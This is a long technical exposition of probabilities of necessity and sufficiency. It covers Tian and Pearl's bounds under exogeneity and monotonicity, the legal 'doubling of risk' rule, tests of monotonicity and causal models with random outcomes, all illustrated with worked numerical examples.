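A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, helps to decide what to adjust for. Tian and Pearl give a condition that guarantees exogeneity: any variable, measured or unmeasured, that influences both the cause and the effect must influence the effect only through the cause. The coin toss that assigns patients in a trial is allowed because it affects recovery only by deciding who gets the drug. Headache severity violates the condition because it has one arrow to taking aspirin and another to relief. Exogeneity can also hold when the condition fails, if two sources of confounding happen to cancel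 exactly, but it isn't safe to assume that they do.

When the background factors behind the different variables are independent, adjusting for all the direct causes of the treatment is enough. Pearl's back-door criterion identifies other sets of covariates that work, which is useful when some direct causes are unmeasured. Both approaches require a correct causal diagram, which the survey alone cannot establish. Researchers who control the cause are in a better position, because randomization removes every arrow into the treatment except the one from the coin toss. Experimenters can do much the same to a language model by choosing its prompts themselves.

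Whether it is reasonable to assume no confounding also depends on who makes the judgment. Dawid and colleagues consider Ann, who had a headache, took aspirin and recovered. An onlooker who learns that Ann took aspirin may infer that her headache was bad, and so should lower his estimate of her chances of recovery both with and without the drug. He therefore cannot assume no confounding. Ann can, because she already knew how bad her headache was and learns nothing new from her own decision about how she would respond. But to use other people's data, she must know about as much about them as she knows about herself, which means comparing herself with people whose headaches were like hers. Dawid and colleagues call these assumptions highly restrictive and often inappropriate.

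### Strong exogeneity

Exogeneity requires y_x and y_x' each to be independent of the cause, while **strong exogeneity** requires the pair to be jointly independent of it. Under strong exogeneity, each of the four response types is as common among cases that received the cause as among cases that did not.

Exogeneity can hold even when strong exogeneity fails. In a group of 100 patients, 50 choose a treatment. Half of these 50 would recover with or without it, and the other half would not recover in either case. Among the 50 who decline, half would recover only if treated and half only if untreated. In both groups, the recovery rate would be 50% with treatment and 50% without it, so exogeneity holds. Strong exogeneity fails because the two groups have no response type in common. PN is 0, because every treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway, and PS is 1, because every untreated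 patient who stayed ill would have recovered with treatment.

Researchers who have both a trial and a survey can test exogeneity by comparing P(y_x) with P(y | x) and P(y_x') with P(y | x'). In Tian and Pearl's drug lawsuit, 16 in 1,000 patients died when assigned the drug, but only 2 in 1,000 died among those who chose it, so exogeneity fails. Strong exogeneity fails too, because it implies exogeneity, but passing the test would not confirm the strong form. In the example of the 100 patients, the trial and the survey would show 50% recovery in every group, the same result as if all four response types were spread evenly. Analysts can also assume that the trial and survey rates differ by no more than a stated amount.

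People who assume strong exogeneity usually do so because they believe that nothing influences both the cause and the outcome. That belief justifies the assumption, as does randomization. Pearl's 1999 derivation of the bounds on PN, PS and PNS used strong exogeneity, but Tian and Pearl found that the bounds need only the weaker condition.

### The three intervals

To get the bounds under exogeneity, we substitute P(y | x) for P(y_x) and P(y | x') for P(y_x') in the Tian–Pearl bounds. The numerator of the lower limit for PN is P(y) − P(y_x'). Since P(y) is an average of P(y | x) and P(y | x') with weights P(x) and P(x'), the numerator becomes

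P(y) − P(y | x') = P(x) · [P(y | x) − P(y | x')].

The denominator is P(x, y), or P(x) · P(y | x), so P(x) cancels. In the upper limit, P(y'_x') − P(x', y') becomes P(x) · P(y' | x'), and P(x) cancels again. The same steps work for PS, with P(x') in place of P(x). The results are

max{0, P(y | x) − P(y | x')} ≤ PNS ≤ min{P(y | x), P(y' | x')}

max{0, P(y | x) − P(y | x')} / P(y | x) ≤ PN ≤ min{1, P(y' | x') / P(y | x)}

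max{0, P(y | x) − P(y | x')} / P(y' | x') ≤ PS ≤ min{1, P(y | x) / P(y' | x')}.

The three intervals no longer depend on how common the cause is. Two conditional rates are enough to compute them, and those rates can come from either a trial or a survey.

Take P(y | x) = 0.7 and P(y | x') = 0.3. PNS then lies between 0.4 and 0.7. PN lies between 0.4/0.7, about 0.57, and 1. PS has the same limits as PN here, because P(y' | x') is also 0.7. These populations reach the two ends:

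| Response type | Lowest PNS | Highest PNS |
|---|---|---|
| Effect either way | 30% | 0% |
| Effect only with the cause | 40% | 70% |
| Effect only without the cause | 0% | 30% |
| Effect neither way | 30% | 0% |

So even a perfect experiment with a large effect leaves PN uncertain by more than 40 percentage points. Exogeneity makes the comparison between the groups fair, but we can't tell from that comparison how many cases the cause prevents. If we assumed that it prevents none (monotonicity), only the first population would be possible.

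Strong exogeneity leaves these intervals as they are, but it ties the three probabilities together. If the causal type is equally common with and without the cause, its share among cases that received the cause is PNS, and dividing by P(y | x) gives

PN = PNS / P(y | x) and, similarly, PS = PNS / P(y' | x').

If further evidence showed that PNS was 0.5 in the example, PN and PS would both be 0.5/0.7, about 0.71. In the earlier example of the 100 patients, where only the weaker condition holds, PNS is 0.25 and P(y | x) is 0.5, so the formula would give a PN of 0.5, but the true value is 0.

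### Adjusted rates and the wrong formula

The headache survey also gave causal rates of 0.7 and 0.3 after adjustment. The formulas above don't apply to these rates, because exogeneity fails in that population as a whole. Using them anyway would give a PN between 0.57 and 1. The adjusted rates describe everyone with a headache, while PN concerns people who chose aspirin and recovered. Tian and Pearl put the adjusted rates into the general bounds, together with the survey's joint probabilities, which gives a lower limit of (0.50 − 0.30)/0.29, or about 0.69.

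In this example the shortcut only makes the interval wider than necessary, but it can also give a false one. Suppose the habits were reversed, so that 400 of the people with mild headaches and 100 of those with severe ones took aspirin, with the relief rates in each row unchanged. The adjusted rates would still be 0.7 and 0.3, but P(x, y) would be 0.41 and the lower limit for PN would fall to 0.20/0.41, about 0.49. An analyst who reported "at least 0.57" would be claiming more than the data support, and the difference could decide a court case.

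Skipping the adjustment altogether can be worse. In Li and Pearl's vaccine example, the trial and the survey together put PNS between 0.33 and 0.41. In the survey, 210 of 660 vaccinated people (32%) and 90 of 840 unvaccinated people (11%) escaped infection. Someone who took these for causal rates would conclude that PNS was between 0.21 and 0.32, an interval entirely below the first.

### Why combined data help only under confounding

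Under exogeneity, a survey adds nothing to what a trial says about PNS. The general lower limit is the largest of four terms. Writing d for P(y | x) − P(y | x'), these become

0, d, P(x) · d and P(x') · d.

The last two are the terms that use the survey. Since P(x) and P(x') are at most 1, both lie between 0 and d, so neither can be the largest unless it ties. For the upper limit, write a for P(y | x) and b for P(y' | x'). The four terms become

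a, b, P(x) · a + P(x') · b and P(x') · a + P(x) · b.

The last two are weighted averages of a and b, so neither can be less than the smaller of a and b. This leaves the interval that the trial gives on its own.

A survey is informative only if confounding is large enough to push one of these terms out of its usual range. The lower limit for PNS rises only when the overall rate P(y) in the survey lies outside the range between the two trial rates. In the vaccine example, P(y) was far below both trial rates, so the survey raised the lower limit. In the headache example, the overall relief rate is 50%, between 30% and 70%, so the lower limit stays at 0.40. The upper limit falls from 0.70 to 0.58 because only 58% of people in the survey either took aspirin and got relief or took none and got no relief.

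A trial alone is not enough for PN and PS, because it gives no information about people who chose the cause. One has to assume exogeneity or also collect a survey. According to *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, either kind of data is enough under ignorability (its name for strong exogeneity), and otherwise one needs both. A survey that merely agrees with the trial leaves the interval for PNS unchanged, but it is still useful because it supports the assumption on which the intervals for PN and PS depend.

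*Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) says the combined bounds on PNS hold "under no unmeasured confounding", but Tian and Pearl's theorem has no such condition. If exogeneity held, the survey terms in the formula would not tighten the bounds. A reader who believed the condition was necessary would therefore discard the survey in the only cases where it could help.

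Polson and colleagues also leave out one of the four upper limits, P(y_x) + P(y'_x') − K, where K is again P(x, y) + P(x', y'). The omission doesn't change the bounds under exogeneity, but with confounding the bounds are no longer sharp, contrary to their claim. For the vaccine, the missing term is 0.53 + 0.52 − 0.64 = 0.41. Without it, the upper limit would be 0.52 and the interval would be more than twice as wide.

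### Doubling of risk

The bounds under exogeneity have had their greatest practical influence in courts. Epidemiologists usually report the risk ratio, RR, which is P(y | x) divided by P(y | x'). Dividing each term in the lower limit for PN by P(y | x) gives

PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR.

In Dawid and colleagues' aspirin trial, 30% of patients recover with aspirin and 12% without it. The risk ratio (RR) is 2.5, so the probability of necessity (PN) is at least 0.6, because at most 12 of every 30 recoveries with aspirin would have happened without it. An RR above 2 puts PN above one half, which satisfies the civil standard of proof, "more probable than not".

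American courts adopted this rule in litigation over the swine flu vaccine. The government stopped its immunization program in December 1976, about eleven weeks after it began, because recently vaccinated people were developing Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. According to the federal court in *Cook v. United States* (1982), the Centers for Disease Control had nearly eighteen weeks of data on cases among both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Under the court's rule, quoted by the legal blog Tortini (2011), the chance that vaccination caused a given case exceeds 50% if the risk to vaccinated people is "greater than two times the risk to unvaccinated persons".

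That is a correct use of the lower limit, provided exogeneity holds. A Texas court went further the same year in *Padgett v. United States*, writing that one can calculate the probability of causation from the relative risk. The relative risk gives only a lower limit for that probability unless one also assumes monotonicity.

The distinction matters when RR is below 2. Suppose 15 in 100,000 exposed people and 10 in 100,000 unexposed people fall ill. RR is 1.5, so PN is at least one third, but it could be as high as 1 if the exposure caused all 15 cases and protected the 10 people who would otherwise have fallen ill. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns against concluding from a low RR that the probability of causation is below 50%. A low RR means only that the data do not show it to be above 50%. Plaintiffs must prove that it is, so they may lose in either case,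 but a judge who thinks the data disprove causation may also dismiss other evidence for it.

Without further assumptions, a defendant could show that PN is below one half only by using its upper bound, P(y' | x') / P(y | x). This bound is below one half only if P(y | x) is more than twice P(y' | x'), which requires more than half of unexposed people to get the illness. No risk ratio could meet this condition for a rare disease such as Guillain–Barré syndrome.

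Confounding can undermine the rule in both directions. Smokers carry lighters, so people who carry one have a much higher risk of lung cancer, but lighters do not cause it. The drug lawsuit shows the opposite error. Users died at one fourteenth of the rate of non-users, yet the drug killed every user who died. Tian and Pearl show how large the correction can be by rewriting the general lower limit as

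PN ≥ (1 − 1/RR) + [P(y | x') − P(y_x')] / P(x, y).

The added term is zero under exogeneity. In the lawsuit, 1 − 1/RR is 1 − 14, or −13. Non-users died at a rate of 0.028 in the survey, against 0.014 in the untreated arm of the trial. Dividing the difference of 0.014 by P(x, y), which is 0.001, gives a correction of 14. Adding this to −13 gives a PN of 1. An error of 1.4 percentage points in the death rate has such a large effect because users who died are so rare. Lawsuits often concern rare injuries, where even slight confounding can make RR a poor guide to PN.

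There are other reasons to be careful with the threshold of 2. *Causality and Association* (2007) notes that courts see only an estimate of RR, and reports a proposal to require the lower end of its 95% confidence interval to exceed 2, which would protect defendants from chance findings. But if an exposure brings forward illnesses that would have occurred later anyway, RR is biased in the defendant's favor.

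Courts disagree about the rule. Tortini lists a 1999 ruling in which a federal appeals court rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. But in 2015 a California appeals court accepted the argument in a case about bladder cancer and the diabetes drug Actos, according to Tortini's *California Actos Decision Embraces Relative-Risk-Greater-Than-Two Argument* (2015).

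### Can group data speak to one plaintiff?

The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark raised a more basic objection in a 1999 article on the swine flu cases. As Tian and Pearl report it, epidemiological evidence may not prove what caused one person's illness, because it cannot account for all of that person's characteristics. Freedman and Stark imply that a court should ask for the probability of causation among people who share the plaintiff's characteristics.

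Tian and Pearl reply that this, taken to the extreme, would make the legal standard meaningless. If one described the plaintiff in every relevant detail, PN would be either 0 or 1, and "more probable than not" would have no role. They believe lawmakers chose those words to tell courts to ignore features without data and use the most specific features for which reliable data exist. PN already accounts for the plaintiff's exposure and injury, which an average effect over the whole population ignores.

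The reply answers the extreme version of the objection but not a moderate one. Suppose half of all people carry a gene variant. Among carriers, an exposure raises the risk of a disease from 1 to 5 in 100,000. Among everyone else, the risk is 1 in 100,000 with or without the exposure. For the two groups together, RR is 3, so PN is at least two thirds, and an exposed patient would win under the doubling rule. But if we know that the patient does not carry the variant, the relevant RR is 1 and the lower limit for PN is 0.

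*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) distinguishes two assumptions using the example of Juanita, who took the drug Lipitor for three years and developed diabetes. Applying group data to her requires ignorability, which means that her choice to take the drug is independent of how she would respond to it. It also requires exchangeability, which means that she is similar enough to the people in the study for their probabilities to apply to her. Randomization can ensure ignorability for the people in a trial, but no study design can guarantee that a particular plaintiff resembles them.

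Tian and Pearl's standard would require a court to use the gene test if reliable data on it existed, so they need not disagree with Freedman and Stark about the test. The two pairs differ over features that nobody has measured. For these features, Tian and Pearl would let the court rely on the group figure, which treats the plaintiff as a random member of the exposed people who fell ill.

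## What further assumption turns the interval into a single number?

Even a perfect trial and a perfect survey together usually leave an interval, because they don't show how many cases the cause protects from the effect. **Monotonicity** is the assumption that it protects none. In symbols, y'_x and y_x' never both hold for the same case. Epidemiologists call this "no prevention" when the cause is a harmful exposure. For a treatment, it means that nobody would recover without it but fail to recover with it.

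Monotonicity is almost self-evident in some settings. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Monotonicity*, give the example of advertising a new product. People who have never heard of the product cannot buy it, so the advertisement cannot prevent a sale. Monotonicity is harder to guarantee in medicine, and Dawid and colleagues call it "a strong, perhaps overstrong, assumption".

### Two of the eight groups disappear

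In the linear program, monotonicity sets p011 and p010 to zero. These are the shares of people who would get the effect only without the cause, with and without the cause respectively. Among cases that received the cause, the equation p111 + p011 = P(y_x') − P(x', y) now gives p111 directly. Subtracting p111 from P(x, y) leaves p101 = P(y) − P(y_x'). Among the other cases, p110 must equal P(x', y), which leaves p100 = P(y_x) − P(y). Therefore

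PNS = P(y_x) − P(y_x')

PN = [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x, y)

PS = [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x', y').

All three probabilities are now **point-identified**, meaning the data and the assumption fix each of them to a single value. A trial is enough to identify PNS, while identifying PN and PS also requires a survey. With a survey alone, monotonicity doesn't narrow any of the three intervals.

In Dawid and Senn's example, 20 of the 70 people who took the treatment recovered, and the trial implies that 11 of the 70 would have recovered without it. Under monotonicity, those 11 must be among the 20, so the treatment cured the other nine and PN is 9/20, or 0.45. Of the 30 people who declined the treatment, 29 would have recovered if treated. These 29 include the ten who recovered without it, so 19 of the 20 who stayed ill would have benefited and PS is 19/20, or 0.95. PNS is (9 + 19)/100, or 0.28.

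These values are the lower ends of the intervals that the same data gave without the assumption. PNS equals the difference between the trial's two arms plus the share of people whom the treatment harms, so it is lowest when that share is zero. The lower limits for PN and PS are the two expressions above, or zero if an expression is negative, which monotonicity rules out.

The lowest value is the cautious one for some questions but not for others. A plaintiff whose PN exceeds one half under monotonicity doesn't have to defend the assumption, because PN can't be lower without it. Mr. B from the drug lawsuit, however, has survived without the drug and wants to know his risk of dying if he takes it. The bounds put this risk between 0.2% and 3.1%. Tian and Pearl note that if the drug never prevents a death, the risk is 0.2%, which was Mr. B's own guess. This assumption gives him the most reassuring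 answer, though it may sound pessimistic about the drug. If the drug would save some people who die without it, it must kill more of the others to produce the same death rate in the trial.

### The excess risk ratio and the relative difference

If exogeneity also holds, we can replace P(y_x) and P(y_x') with the observed rates P(y | x) and P(y | x'). The formulas then simplify in the same way as the bounds did:

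PNS = P(y | x) − P(y | x')

PN = [P(y | x) − P(y | x')] / P(y | x) = 1 − 1/RR

PS = [P(y | x) − P(y | x')] / [1 − P(y | x')].

Epidemiologists knew all three formulas long before anyone derived them this way. The first is the risk difference. The second is the **excess risk ratio** (ERR), the share of exposed people's risk that is in excess of unexposed people's risk. The third is the **relative difference**, a measure of how susceptible a population is to a risk factor. The psychologist Patricia Cheng uses this third formula for causal power, her term for the effect of a cause when all other causes of the outcome are suppressed.

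In the aspirin trial of Dawid and colleagues, 30% of patients recover with aspirin and 12% without it. Under both assumptions, aspirin cures 18 patients in 100, so PNS is 0.18. Those 18 are among the 30 who recover with aspirin, so PN is 0.6. They are also among the 88 who would stay ill without it, so PS is about 0.20.

Monotonicity and exogeneity together imply strong exogeneity, meaning that each response type is equally common with and without the cause. Under monotonicity, the cases that would get the effect without the cause are exactly those that would get it either way, and exogeneity makes them equally common in both groups. The same argument applies to cases that would not get the effect either way. The only remaining type, cases that would get the effect only with the cause, must therefore also be equally common in both groups.

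The excess risk ratio is often given names such as "attributable fraction", which suggest that it measures causation. Tian and Pearl consider these names mistaken, because the ratio only compares two observed rates. Without exogeneity, those rates may differ for reasons unrelated to the cause, as lung cancer rates do between people who carry lighters and people who don't. With exogeneity but without monotonicity, the ratio gives only a lower limit on the probability of necessity.

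Doctors run into the same problem with the "number needed to treat", the number of patients one must treat to prevent one bad outcome. Trialists compute it as 1 divided by the difference in outcome rates between the two arms. According to Mueller and Pearl, it should be 1/PNS, which gives the same answer only under monotonicity. For the men in their drug example, the usual formula gives about 3.6 and theirs gives about 2. The disagreement is partly about whether to subtract the deaths the drug causes from the lives it saves. Treating 100 men would save 49 and kill 21, so a doctor must treat about two men for each life saved, but about 3.6 for each life gained on balance. A patient deciding whether to take the drug would want to know both the 49 and the 21.

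### Correcting for confounding

When monotonicity holds but exogeneity fails, the excess risk ratio needs the same correction as the lower limit for PN. The numerator of PN, P(y) − P(y_x'), is the sum of P(y) − P(y | x') and P(y | x') − P(y_x'). Dividing P(y) − P(y | x') by P(x, y) gives the excess risk ratio, because P(y) is an average of the rates with and without the cause. So

PN = ERR + [P(y | x') − P(y_x')] / P(x, y).

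Tian and Pearl call this sum the corrected excess risk ratio. In the lawsuit, it is −13 + 14 = 1. The headache survey is a less extreme example. In it, 58% of aspirin takers and 42% of non-takers got relief, so the excess risk ratio is 0.16/0.58, about 0.28. Adjusting for severity showed that only 30% of people would get relief if nobody took aspirin. The correction is therefore (0.42 − 0.30)/0.29, about 0.41, and PN is about 0.69. From the uncorrected ratio alone, we would have thought that aspirin probably was not responsible for a taker's relief.

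The correction involves only outcomes without the cause. If people who react badly to a drug tend to avoid it, exogeneity fails, but the excess risk ratio still gives the right PN as long as users and non-users would have fared equally well without the drug. Tian and Pearl point out that other researchers had worried unnecessarily about such differences in susceptibility. For PS, the outcomes with the cause matter instead.

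The table, adapted from Tian and Pearl, shows what each combination of assumptions and data yields for PN when the cause raises the risk.

| Exogeneity | Monotonicity | Trial alone | Survey alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | Assumed | ERR | ERR | ERR |
| Assumed | Not assumed | ERR or higher | ERR or higher | ERR or higher |
| Not assumed | Assumed | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | ERR plus correction |
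| Not assumed | Not assumed | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Tian–Pearl bounds |

Monotonicity without exogeneity doesn't help an investigator who has only survey data or only trial data, because the survey doesn't give P(y_x') and the trial doesn't give P(x, y).

### Testing monotonicity

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), a machine-learning paper, describes monotonicity as plausible but untestable. Monotonicity is nearly untestable with a trial alone, where the obvious check is whether the effect is at least as common with the cause as without it. Combining a trial with a survey allows a stronger test.

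Suppose monotonicity holds, and take a case that would have the effect without the cause. It would have the effect with the cause too, so it has the effect in the survey whether or not it received the cause. Similarly, any case that has the effect in the survey would have it if given the cause. The probabilities must therefore be in this order:

P(x', y) ≤ P(y_x') ≤ P(y) ≤ P(y_x) ≤ 1 − P(x, y').

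Any two studies of the same population must satisfy the first and last inequalities, with or without monotonicity. The middle two test monotonicity. Tian and Pearl showed that if data satisfy the whole chain, some monotone model reproduces the data exactly, so these data allow no stronger test.

The data for men in Mueller and Pearl's drug example violate monotonicity. In the survey 70% of the men survive, but only 49% would survive if everyone took the drug, which is impossible if the drug never kills anyone. An analyst who assumed monotonicity anyway would put PNS at 0.28 instead of 0.49 and would miss the 21% of men whom the drug would kill. Li and Pearl's vaccine data also violate monotonicity, because a smaller share of people escaped infection in the survey than in either arm of the trial.

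Mueller and Pearl's 2023 paper applies the test to another invented lawsuit. A man who took an antidepressant and stayed depressed claims that he would have recovered without it. The company replies that its drug cannot prolong depression. In its trial, 58% recover with the drug and 47% without it. In a survey, 60% of patients take the drug and 30% of them recover, while 50% of the others recover. Overall, 38% of the surveyed patients recover, which is less than the trial's 47% recovery rate without the drug, so the data contradict the company's claim. The drug must keep at least 9% of all patients from recovering.

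Mueller and Pearl conclude that the man has a strong claim, but their figures don't show that he should win. Of every 100 patients, 60 take the drug and 42 of those stay depressed. The trial implies that 27 of the 60 would have recovered without it. Between nine and 27 of the 42 who stayed depressed would therefore have recovered without the drug, so the chance that it prolonged this man's depression is between 21% and 64%. That range doesn't settle whether the drug "more probably than not" prolonged it.

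A violation of the middle inequalities can also mean that the two studies sampled different populations. If a trial recruited sicker patients than the survey, survival could be lower in both trial arms even though the drug harms nobody. The data don't show which explanation is correct. If there are strong grounds for monotonicity, as with the new product, a violation indicates that the samples came from different populations.

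Passing the test does not prove monotonicity. Dawid and Senn's figures pass, since 0.21 ≤ 0.30 ≤ 0.49, yet PNS could be as high as 0.40, in which case the treatment would harm 12% of patients. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show that the test is equivalent to checking that the average effect is not negative either among people who received the cause or among people who did not. It therefore misses harm to some members of a group if at least as many others in that group benefit. Under exogeneity, P(y) lies between the two trial rates whenever the average effect is positive, so the survey cannot refute monotonicity.

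Data can prove monotonicity only in special cases, such as when nobody has the effect without the cause or everybody has it with the cause. The women in Mueller and Pearl's drug example are another case, because their upper limit for PNS exactly equals the difference between the arms, which implies that the drug harmed none of them. But a finite sample cannot establish that the two are exactly equal.

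Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025), in *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population*, ask whether a trial alone might reveal more if one cares only about the people in it. They count monotonicity as satisfied if all effects go in the same direction, whether helpful or harmful. Suppose a trial has two patients, one of whom is randomly chosen for treatment. If one patient would recover with or without treatment and the other would stay ill regardless, exactly one recovers. If one would recover only if treated and the other only if untreated, either both recover or both stay ill. Repeating the random assignment many times would distinguish these two cases, but a trial assigns treatment only once.

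In practice, we can therefore learn little from a trial about whether the assumption holds. Chen and colleagues consider a trial of 30 patients, half of them treated, and use the most powerful test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The test detects the violation 31% of the time if the treatment would harm 18 patients and help the other 12, but never if it would harm 17 and help 13. They prove that, averaged over similar populations, no such test can detect violations more than 12.6% of the time, however large the trial.

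### Limited harm and other recent work

An analyst who doubts monotonicity can assume that the cause harms at most a share ε of people. PNS then cannot exceed P(y_x) − P(y_x') + ε. In Mueller and Pearl's example, this difference is 0.09 in the trial, and the trial and survey together put PNS between 0.3275 and 0.5275. The company learns from the drug's chemistry that the drug can harm at most 24% of patients, which lowers the upper limit to 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. The limit on harm must come from outside the data, because the general bounds already use all the information in the data.

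Small departures from monotonicity can turn the single number back into a wide interval. Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, reanalyze a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to regular classes, regular classes with a teacher's aide, or small classes. They estimate the share of pupils who would score in the bottom quarter in a regular class, with or without an aide, but above it in a small class. Without further assumptions, the share is between 0% and 26.1%. It is at least 6.4% if adding an aide never lowers a pupil's score level, and at most 6.4% if moving from a class with an aide to a small class never lowers it, so the two assumptions together give exactly 6.4%. Allowing each assumption to fail for 5% of pupils widens this to an interval from 1.4% to 11.4%.

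When an outcome has more than two levels, monotonicity may not be enough to give a single number. Suppose half of untreated pupils score 0 and half score 1, while half of treated pupils score 1 and half score 2. Everyone may have gained one point, or half the pupils may have gained two and the rest nothing. Both cases satisfy monotonicity because nobody loses points. Hashimoto and colleagues get a single number by also assuming that no pupil gains more than one point.

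*Counterfactual Identification Under Monotonicity Constraints* (Maiti, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the method to larger causal models. Its algorithm takes a causal diagram with monotonicity assumptions and identifies counterfactual probabilities from combinations of trial and survey data.

Some machine-learning methods make a related assumption that an unobserved background factor always pushes the outcome in the same direction, whether or not the cause is present. For a yes-or-no outcome with one such factor, this implies that the cause never helps some cases while harming others. If the direction reverses when the cause is present, PNS is at the top of the interval that a trial allows instead of the bottom. In the simulations in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026), methods that assumed a fixed direction did well when reversals were weak. When reversals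 were common, a new method that learns the direction made much smaller errors and got the direction right about 97% of the time. Such a method can't learn the direction from a trial with a yes-or-no outcome, because the recovery rates are the same with or without a reversal.

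## Do the bounds hold if outcomes are partly random?

All the results so far assume that each case has one definite outcome with the cause and one without it, and that outcomes look random only because we don't know the background factors. Dawid objected to this assumption in 2000. Nobody can observe both outcomes of the same case, so no data can show how the two are related, even though conclusions may depend on that relationship. He also called the assumption "fatalistic", because it implies that a patient's response to a treatment is fixed before she takes it.

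*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* raises a related difficulty with structural models. The background factor must include everything that, together with the drug, determines whether a patient develops diabetes. It is hard to understand what this would include, let alone list it all.

### The structural reply

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that physical laws also describe conditions nobody observed. Ohm's law gives the voltage a resistor would have had at a different current, though nobody can pass two currents through it at once. Pearl takes the background factor to be all the conditions that might affect a person's reaction, including those that arise after treatment, so a patient's response isn't fixed at the time of treatment. He exempts only quantum phenomena from this account.

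Pearl also argued that PN is testable. Researchers could follow people through many headaches and check whether those aspirin helped before are more likely than average to benefit again. This works if each person always responds in the same way. But suppose a woman gets relief from 70% of the headaches she treats and 30% of those she doesn't. We can't tell from her record, however long, whether aspirin makes the difference in 40% of her headaches or in 70%, because she never both treats and doesn't treat the same headache, just as no patient in a trial is both treated and untreated.

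Giving up potential outcomes would leave courts unable to say what caused a past event. Dawid and colleagues concede that there is currently no alternative for such questions. But one can keep potential outcomes without assuming that hidden factors determine them. Tian and Pearl allowed for this in a footnote by letting the outcome in a given background state have a probability instead of being certain. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) traces such models back to epidemiologists in the 1980s.

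Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that a causal model may need chance even if the world is deterministic. Suppose an outcome copies a background variable that can be 1, 2 or 3, and a model records only whether the variable is 1. If it isn't, nothing in the model determines whether the outcome is 2 or 3. A variable that separates 2 from 3 can't be added, because Beckers requires that any two variables in a model can vary independently. The new variable would therefore also have to divide the value 1, which by assumption can't be divided.

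The usual reply is to choose better variables, but Beckers objects that nobody has a good rule for choosing them. His example still has a deterministic description at the finer level, which could give different counterfactual answers from a model that includes chance. He leaves this possibility for later work, partly because many useful concepts, such as inflation or civil war, have no settled translation into finer terms.

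### Counterfactuals with chance in them

Watson and Beckers let outcomes stay random even after one fixes every cause, including the latent (unmeasured) ones. They compute a counterfactual probability in four steps:

1. Take a background state. It sets three probabilities: *a*, the chance of receiving the cause; *b*, the chance of the effect with the cause; and *c*, the chance of the effect without it.
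2. Keep what happened. If a case received the cause and had the effect, its outcome with the cause is now certain, as the consistency rule requires.
3. Leave the other condition alone. The chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause is still 1 − *c*.
4. Average over the background states that could have produced the case, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

PNS is then the average of *b*(1 − *c*) over the population. PN is the average of *ab*(1 − *c*), divided by P(x, y), and PS is the average of (1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *c*), divided by P(x', y').

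Step 3 makes the two potential outcomes independent within each background state. The justification is that the model must be causally complete, meaning it includes every cause of the outcome. Any remaining variation is pure chance, so the outcome under one condition carries no information about the outcome under the other. Beckers finds the same independence assumption in several earlier proposals, including one that Dawid sketched in 2000.

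He also cites a Russian roulette example by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. A player spins and fires a revolver that has one bullet and either six or seven chambers. The risks of death differ by 1/6 − 1/7, or 1/42. But if the two spins are independent, the chance that the player would die with the six-chamber gun and survive with the seven-chamber gun is 1/6 × 6/7, or 1/7.

### The bounds stay the same

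Without further restrictions, the Tian–Pearl bounds apply to these random models unchanged. Watson and Beckers call this inheritance. To prove it, we start with any random model, which gives a probability for each of the eight combinations of cause received, outcome with the cause and outcome without it. We can then build a deterministic model with eight background states, one for each combination, and give them those probabilities. This model matches the random one on everything the bounds depend on. Conversely, every deterministic model is a random model whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Both kinds of model therefore allow exactly the same values of PN, PS and PNS.

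However, the quantities mean something slightly different in a random model. A person need not belong to any response type, so PNS is an average chance instead of a share of people. The proof also implies that no trial or survey can show which kind of model is correct.

### Three answers from the same two rates

The models differ once one adds assumptions. If there are no latent variables, every case has the same *b* and *c*, which are simply the observed rates. Then

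PN = P(y' | x'), PS = P(y | x) and PNS = P(y | x) · P(y' | x').

For the earlier rates of 0.7 with the cause and 0.3 without it, PNS under independence is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49. It was 0.40 under monotonicity and between 0.40 and 0.70 under exogeneity alone. The table shows how often each pair of outcomes occurs under monotonicity, under independence and at the top of the interval.

| Outcomes | Monotonicity | No latent variables | Top of the interval |
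|---|---|---|---|
| Effect either way | 30% | 21% | 0% |
| Effect only with the cause (PNS) | 40% | 49% | 70% |
| Effect only without the cause | 0% | 9% | 30% |
| Effect neither way | 30% | 21% | 0% |
| **PN** | 0.57 | 0.70 | 1 |

The answers differ because of the 30% of cases that would have the effect without the cause. Under monotonicity, all of these cases would also have the effect with the cause. Under independence, only 70% of them would, as in any other group of cases. Exogeneity alone does not restrict the share, so it could be anything from none to all.

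Having no latent variables is a much stronger condition than exogeneity. A randomized trial guarantees exogeneity, but its patients still differ from one another. In the earlier headache example, the overall rates are also 0.7 and 0.3, but mild headaches go away 90% of the time with aspirin and 50% without it, while severe ones go away 50% of the time with aspirin and 10% without it. Suppose severity is the only background cause and the rest is chance. PNS is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for mild headaches and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for severe ones, so it is 0.45 overall. The product formula gives 0.49, which is too high because people who do well with aspirin also tend to do well without it.

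### The margin condition

Analysts who believe that outcomes are partly random, but can't list all the causes, can still narrow the interval. They can assume Watson and Beckers' **margin condition**, under which no background state makes an outcome certain or nearly certain. With a margin of 0.1, the effect has a 10% to 90% chance in every case, with or without the cause. A similar margin can apply to the chance of receiving the cause.

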